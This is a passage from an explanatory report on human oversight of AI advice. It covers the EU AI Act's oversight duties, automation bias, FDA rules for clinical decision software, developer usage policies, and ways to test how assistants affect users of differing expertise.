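These rules don't apply yet. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them. They will apply to stand-alone systems, such as those for hiring, from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and to systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028. The amendment also weakened a related duty, so organisations must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI rather than ensure that it is sufficient.

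Article 26's requirements for competence and authority fit the evidence well, since experts resist wrong advice better than novices on at least some tasks, and overseers can't correct mistakes without the power to do so. But the article doesn't specify how an employer should establish competence. If employers rely on job titles or years of service, they will often choose unsuitable overseers, and they won't notice when an overseer's skill declines.

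The evidence that being aware of automation bias prevents it is much weaker. A 20-hour course on AI didn't stop a chatbot's mistakes from misleading physicians, though it may have helped. Article 14 mentions only the danger of relying on AI too much. The radiologists Agarwal and colleagues studied gave the AI too little weight, and a warning about automation bias could have made that worse. It would be better to tell overseers which kinds of cases the system gets wrong.

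Neither article explicitly requires employers to give overseers enough time, though "necessary support" could include it. Laux and Ruschemeier point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that responsibility for automation bias is divided unevenly between suppliers and the organisations that use their systems. A supplier can put a warning on the screen, but the employer decides how many cases an overseer must check per hour.

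The law is stricter about systems that identify people from their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Two checkers who each catch half of the AI's mistakes would together catch three quarters if they erred independently, but fewer if the same convincing match misled both.

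For other systems, Article 14 requires oversight in proportion to the risk, without requiring a person to approve every output. This seems to allow cases to be divided between people and AI if somebody monitors the AI's share and can stop it. The flexibility is sensible because the best arrangement depends on how accurate the AI is and how well its checkers choose when to disagree.

Neither article sets a standard for how many errors an overseer should catch, which is the main gap. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that traditional compliance tests can't easily address a requirement for effective oversight. It adds that Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa already have similar but less specific rules on human involvement.

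A regulator could ask for the two rates that determine whether a checker helps: the share of the AI's wrong answers that the checker corrects and the share of its right answers that the checker overrules. Estimating the first to within 10 percentage points would take about 100 AI errors. If the AI is wrong 5% of the time, a checker would need to review about 2,000 ordinary cases to see that many. An employer could get an estimate sooner by planting errors among old cases, but if the planted errors are too frequent, checkers will be more alert than they are in their normal work.

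## How to offer one assistant to users of mixed expertise

An employer can choose who checks an AI's output and test that person first, but the developer of a general-purpose assistant can't choose who uses it. Anyone can open ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini and ask about anything, and the assistant usually has no information about them beyond what they type.

An answer that serves an expert may mislead a beginner. Suppose a user asks about taking ibuprofen with blood-pressure tablets, and the assistant replies that the combination can harm the kidneys, especially if the patient also takes a diuretic. A pharmacist would check whether any of the patient's tablets is a diuretic. A patient may not know that one of her tablets is a diuretic, and may conclude that the danger doesn't apply to her.

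Developers have three main options. They can restrict some uses to verified professionals. Supporters of this policy say that people should get high-stakes advice only if they have the training to judge it, and that a licence is the best available proof of that training. Developers can instead give everyone the same answers with a warning. Supporters of this approach say that adults can decide for themselves and that many have no professional to ask. Finally, developers can have the assistant adapt its answers to the user's apparent expertise, as a doctor does when she explains the same illness differently to a colleague and to a patient.

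### Restricting the tool to professionals

OpenEvidence, for example, is an AI service that answers medical questions only for verified clinicians. The medical journal *JAMA* published the first large study of its use on 15 October 2026. According to Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026), the study covers 952,008 American clinicians who sent about 271 million questions between January 2024 and June 2026.

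These clinicians often asked about areas of medicine they don't practise, with the share of such questions ranging from 35% in one specialty to 88% in emergency medicine. A licence therefore shows that a user has medical training, but not that she has expertise in what she is asking about.

The top of that range probably overstates the problem. The researchers used a language model to sort the questions by topic, as Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* explains, and emergency doctors treat problems from every specialty. An emergency doctor's question about a heart attack might count as cardiology, even though heart attacks are a routine part of emergency medicine.

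But a clinician may also be unable to answer the questions she asks the tool about her own field, because people tend to look up what they don't know. So her unaided accuracy on the questions she brings to the tool is probably lower than her accuracy across her work as a whole.

About a third of physicians' questions concerned treatment, and only 13.9% concerned diagnosis. *OpenEvidence* (2026), a French-language article about the study, points out that most published evaluations of such tools test diagnosis or exam questions, so little is known about how reliable they are on treatments and doses. UW–Madison School of Pharmacy's *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (2026) reports that OpenEvidence recommended a dangerously high dose of one drug and misread some research. A doctor prescribing an unfamiliar drug might miss a dosing error that a pharmacist could notice at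 once.

Physicians within ten years of graduating used OpenEvidence most relative to their numbers in the workforce, followed by residents and fellows. Restricting access by licence therefore lets in many people who are still learning. An editorial published with the study raises the question of whether the tool's summaries help young doctors learn or let them skip the effort that builds clinical reasoning.

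Three of the study's authors work for OpenEvidence, and the JAMA Network licenses content to the company. These ties matter more for what the study did not measure, which is whether the answers were right and whether patients benefited. They give no obvious reason to doubt the figures on out-of-field questions, which don't make the product look good.

A tool reserved for clinicians may not give better answers than a general-purpose model. TechTarget describes a test in which general-purpose models did better than the clinical tools OpenEvidence and UpToDate on exam questions, on items that measured agreement with expert clinicians, and on 100 real clinical questions. On the 500 exam questions, Gemini scored 97.4%, Claude 90.2% and OpenEvidence 89.6%. Claude beat OpenEvidence by only three questions, and fluent writing may have influenced the clinicians who judged the answers to the real questions.

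Restriction also excludes the people who may have most to gain. In the worked example with an AI that is right 85% of the time, the novice gained 22.5 points and the selective expert 3.75. Supporters of restriction can reply that an accuracy score treats all mistakes as equally harmful, and that nurses and pharmacists may catch a doctor's bad decision before it reaches the patient, while a lay user at home has no such protection. But a lay user who can't use a restricted tool will probably ask an unrestricted one.

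### Where American law draws the line

American law treats the same medical advice differently depending on who receives it. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that supports medical decisions escapes regulation as a medical device only if it meets four conditions. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains them in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), its final guidance, which dates from 29 January 2026:

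- The software does not analyse medical images or signals, such as the trace of a heartbeat.
- It works from medical information, such as symptoms, test results and published guidelines.
- It supports a health professional's decision and does not replace her judgement.
- It lets her review the basis of its recommendations, so that she doesn't rely mainly on them.

Software that gives recommendations to patients or their caregivers counts as a device. A program that lists asthma treatments could therefore be exempt from regulation if it is for doctors but not if it is for patients. In practice the difference is smaller, because the FDA chooses not to enforce its requirements for some low-risk software.

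Whether users can check advice depends on their time as well as their training. The FDA says that software for urgent decisions can't meet the fourth condition, because a professional is unlikely to have time to check the advice. Part of its reasoning is that automation bias increases under time pressure. For example, the FDA doesn't intend to regulate a program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble from her weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but it would regulate the same program if it predicted her risk over the next 24 hours.

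The fourth condition concerns whether a professional can review the basis of the advice, not whether she does so or would notice a mistake. Showing her the sources may even make her more likely to accept a wrong answer. In a study by Chanda and colleagues, dermatology physicians gave up their own right answers far more often when they thought a cited source supported the AI's wrong one. The four conditions also don't distinguish specialists from generalists, so a doctor asking about an unfamiliar disease counts as able to review the answer.

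The trade publication MedTech Dive reports that commercial chatbots don't currently come under the FDA's authority. It adds that the FDA has authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but none that uses generative AI. The law is therefore strictest about software made to advise patients, but many patients instead use general-purpose chatbots that the FDA doesn't review.

In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency is considering whether tools for patients are riskier because patients may be less able to judge the output. The agency also asks about tools for generalists rather than specialists, and about chatbots that start with general information and become more directive as the conversation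 continues.

The question about generalists treats expertise as varying among licensed professionals, so it addresses the JAMA study's finding. However, the FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that it proposes no change in policy.

### What the developers require

OpenAI lets anyone ask ChatGPT a medical or legal question, but it restricts what its customers can build. Its *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit people from offering others a tool that gives tailored advice requiring a licence, unless a licensed professional has "appropriate involvement". Customers also can't claim that the AI holds professional credentials or automate high-stakes medical or legal actions without human review.

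The October 2025 version more broadly prohibited the "provision of tailored advice that requires a license" without a professional's involvement. Baker Donelson's *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies* explains that users could still ask for such advice and that the change was essentially an attempt to limit liability, though some readers might have thought they could no longer ask ChatGPT about a rash or a lease. The new wording makes it clearer that the rule applies to people who build tools for others.

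Anthropic's *Usage Policy* sets extra requirements for uses that are more likely to harm individuals. According to *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, a summary by the terms-tracking service ConductAtlas, these uses include legal and medical recommendations in the version that took effect on 12 November 2026. A qualified person must review the output, and users must be told that it involves AI. Anthropic says in *Usage policy update* that the requirements apply when consumers see the output, but not in dealings between businesses. That exemption makes sense if business users can judge the output, but the evidence on experts only partly supports that assumption.

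Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* describes disclaimers about legal advice as one way OpenAI, Google and Anthropic try to shift liability to users. A disclaimer may help a company in court even if it doesn't help users notice mistakes.

In effect, OpenAI uses restriction for some products and warnings for others. If a tenant asks about her eviction through another company's legal chatbot built on OpenAI's models, a lawyer should be involved. If she asks ChatGPT, she gets an answer without one. The policy doesn't define appropriate involvement or require the professional to know the relevant area of law, so she may have little protection even when she uses the legal chatbot.

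### The same answers with a warning

Developers can easily add a warning that AI can make mistakes, without knowing who will read it. Its effect depends on whether people become more selective or just take less advice. Suppose a general warning makes users half as likely to switch to the AI's answer, whether that answer is right or wrong. In the formula for tasks with two possible answers, r and w both halve, so the gain or loss from the advice halves too. A better warning would make users half as likely to follow wrong advice without affecting how often they follow right advice.

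The table shows both effects for the three users in the worked example when the AI is right 85% of the time. Each figure is the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with working alone.

| User | No warning | General warning (halves r and w) | Selective warning (halves only w) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice who yields in 90% of disagreements | +22.5 | +11.3 | +26.6 |
| Expert who yields in 90% of disagreements | −4.5 | −2.3 | +1.6 |
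| Expert who is selective | +3.8 | +1.9 | +4.4 |

A general warning helps only the expert whom the AI was making less accurate, and it halves the novice's benefit. It could still be worthwhile if wrong advice does much more harm than right advice does good. Without a warning, the AI corrects about 3.8 of the novice's mistakes for every right answer it changes to a wrong one, so she is better off taking less advice if each new mistake does more than about 3.8 times as much harm as each correction does good.

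Experiments give little reason to expect that a brief warning would make people more selective about which AI advice they follow. A chatbot's serious mistakes misled physicians even after they had taken a 20-hour course on AI. In the experiments Vaccaro and colleagues collected, displaying the AI's confidence made no significant difference to how well people performed with its help. The radiologists Agarwal and colleagues studied already gave the AI too little weight, so a warning could have made them ignore more good advice.

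A warning about a specific answer is more likely to help than a general disclaimer. "AI can make mistakes" applies equally to every sentence, so it can't help a user decide which one to doubt. If the assistant instead tells a patient that its advice on ibuprofen depends on whether any of her tablets is a diuretic, and offers to check their names, she can act on the warning.

### Adapting the answer to the user

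Supporters of adaptation argue that beginners and experts need different things from an answer. A beginner may need a single next step and an explanation of unfamiliar terms, while an expert may want the evidence, the exceptions and the alternatives. Extra guidance can help beginners, as the roadmap of topics seemed to help the novices in Anand and Idan's study.

It is harder to know which format suits whom. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, written explanations seemed to suit lay people better than doctors, but those results are too weak to justify giving the two groups different formats, such as explanations only for patients.

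The assistant also has to work out who is asking, and even fairly accurate guesses can do more harm than good when most users are lay people. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 people who ask a health question are clinicians. The assistant recognises 80 of them but also mistakes 10% of the 900 lay users for clinicians, so 90 of the 170 people who get the expert version are lay users. Adapting the answer is better than giving everyone the lay version only if the benefit to each recognised clinician is more than about 1.1 times the harm to each misjudged lay user.

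The way users write is an unreliable clue to their expertise. A patient who has lived with a rare disease for years may use its technical vocabulary without knowing much about the drug she asks about, while a nurse typing quickly on her phone may sound like a beginner. If the assistant gives fewer cautions to people who sound sure of themselves, it will protect confident but mistaken users least. ChatGPT Health showed a similar weakness, as it was much more likely to recommend less urgent care when the case description played down the symptoms.

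Underestimating what a user knows can also do harm. A simplified answer might leave out the dose adjustment that a doctor needs for a patient with kidney disease. It might also leave out useful detail that a lay user, such as a parent who has managed a child's epilepsy for ten years, could have understood.

Sometimes the user's purpose matters more than her expertise. An engineer who asks for the solution to an equation probably wants the solution, but a student may learn less if she gets it, as in the high-school mathematics trial. An assistant that receives only the equation can't determine whether to give the solution.

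The assistant can avoid some of this guesswork by asking questions. In the Fitbit trial, the chatbots that asked follow-up questions were more accurate than the one that let users lead, though they adapted to users' symptoms, not their expertise. A specific question such as "Do you know whether any of your tablets is a diuretic?" is easier to answer reliably than "Are you an expert?", and it checks whether the user has the knowledge that matters for this answer.

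Developers could also give everyone the same answer, starting with the safest next step and the facts it depends on, followed by the technical detail. Misjudging a user's expertise would then matter much less, because a doctor would only have to read an extra line or two and a patient could stop before the detail. The FDA similarly suggests that software for professionals prioritize the information most relevant to the decision and make further detail available, to avoid overloading the user.

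### Admitting ignorance

An assistant that admits when it doesn't know an answer gives the kind of selective warning described above. It tells the user to rely on something else for that question without making her doubt its other answers.

Developers can measure how often a model guesses by calculating its guessing rate. Of the questions the model can't answer correctly, this is the share to which it gives a wrong answer instead of "I don't know."

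Suppose three models each know the answers to 70 of 100 questions but guess at different rates on the other 30. The table shows how much difference this would make.

| Guessing rate | Wrong answers | Admissions of ignorance | Share of given answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 18 | 12 | 80% |
| 30% | 9 | 21 | 89% |
| 10% | 3 | 27 | 96% |

A user who can't check the answers and trusts them all would be misled by about one in five from the model that guesses most, and about one in 25 from the model that guesses least. Both models give the same number of right answers, so a test that counted only those would rank them equally.

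Users who can't or don't check the AI's advice, including some who know the subject well, benefit most when it admits ignorance instead of giving a wrong answer. In the worked example, wrong advice lowers the novice's accuracy from 60% to 6% and the selective expert's only from 90% to 81%. If the AI admits ignorance on those questions instead, the novice regains 54 points and the selective expert 9. The expert who yields in 90% of disagreements would regain 81 points, more than the novice, because she has more right answers to lose.

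A lay user with no answer of her own gains nothing on this measure, because she would have been wrong either way, but she may gain a lot in practice. If she learns that the assistant can't reliably give the right dose, she can call a pharmacist, whereas she might take a wrong dose if the assistant stated it confidently.

A model with a low guessing rate may decline questions that it would have answered correctly, which does the most harm where the user has nobody else to ask. Developers should therefore report the guessing rate alongside the share of all questions that the model answers correctly. A health chatbot can also give bad advice because the user left something out. It needs to recognise when its information about the patient is incomplete, and a low guessing rate on factual questions doesn't guarantee that it can.

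### What a developer could measure before release

Testing a model alone can't show how it will affect different users, because even a more accurate model can make some of them less accurate. In the Oxford trial, models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time when tested alone, but people who used them were worse at naming one than people who used their usual sources.

Suppose a new version is right 90% of the time, up from 85%, and also writes more convincingly. The selective expert now accepts 80% of its corrections, up from 60%, but when it is wrong she gives up half of her right answers, up from a tenth. Her accuracy with the AI falls from 93.75% to 92.7%. The novice still adopts the AI's answer in 90% of disagreements, and her accuracy rises from 82.5% to 87%. If nine in ten users are novices, average accuracy rises by about 4 percentage points, and a developer who looked only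 at the average would miss the harm to experts.

To find such differences, a developer could recruit lay users, trainees, professionals working outside their field, and specialists. A short unaided test on the topic would measure their expertise better than their job titles would. The developer would randomly assign people in each group to their usual sources, the current assistant, or the new one. Participants using an assistant would answer before and after seeing its advice, and the developer would make sure some of the advice was wrong. At the end, the developer would tell all participants the correct answers.

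The developer could report r and w for each group, along with how much harm the remaining mistakes would do. To estimate a w of about 30% to within 5 percentage points, it would need about 320 decisions in which the person was right and the AI wrong. If everyone receives four wrong suggestions, the developer would need at least 90 specialists who are right 90% of the time, or at least 200 lay users who are right 40% of the time. The lay group costs more to test because its members are right less often, but a large company could easily afford it.

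Grading the results requires people who know the subject. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng and colleagues (2026) had 149 physicians compare the answers AI tools gave to 620 real questions from OpenEvidence users, and matched each question to graders in the right specialty. This is a good way to find out which answers are best, but it doesn't show what the doctor who asked would have done with each answer, and she may have been asking about something outside her own specialty.

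The FDA's discussion paper considers both kinds of test. According to RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, the agency is considering assessing devices partly the way human clinicians are credentialed. Digital Health Insights quotes the FDA as saying that the right comparison might involve the clinician and device working together, and that it may matter whether the benchmark is a generalist or a specialist. Another of the FDA's ideas is "shadow deployment", in which the device runs during real care but its advice doesn't influence any decisions. This would show how often the AI is wrong on ordinary cases, but not who would follow its advice.

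The developer should also test people's skill afterwards. Nonalgorithmic suggests comparing how well residents solve the same problems without the tool at the start and end of their training. This needs a comparison group with less access to AI, because residents should improve over their training anyway. Nonalgorithmic also suggests measuring how often clinicians check an answer and whether they check less as they come to trust the tool. The developer could collect some of this data from its own logs, such as how often users open a cited source, though opening a source doesn't mean someone read it critically.

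A brain-imaging study that Nonalgorithmic describes suggests why the two measures may be linked. Scarampi, Sachdeva and colleagues at University College London showed 36 young adults pictures and told them to remember them, forget them, or rely on a reminder that would come with the test. When people expected a reminder, a computer model classified 76% of their brain activity patterns as forgetting. This may be an efficient use of memory, but the researchers note that people may keep some trace to check whether the reminder is accurate. The experiment used pictures in a single session, so it can't show that doctors who use AI forget medicine.

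Testing whether users lose skill would take months, too long for a developer that releases a new model every few weeks to wait. The developer could give the same volunteers the same tests without AI every few months and compare their results with those of people who agreed to use AI less. Before each release, it would only need to run the faster tests of which users follow wrong advice. If one group of users does worse on a certain kind of question with the new assistant than with their usual sources, the developer could change how the assistant handles those questions without withdrawing the assistant from everyone.
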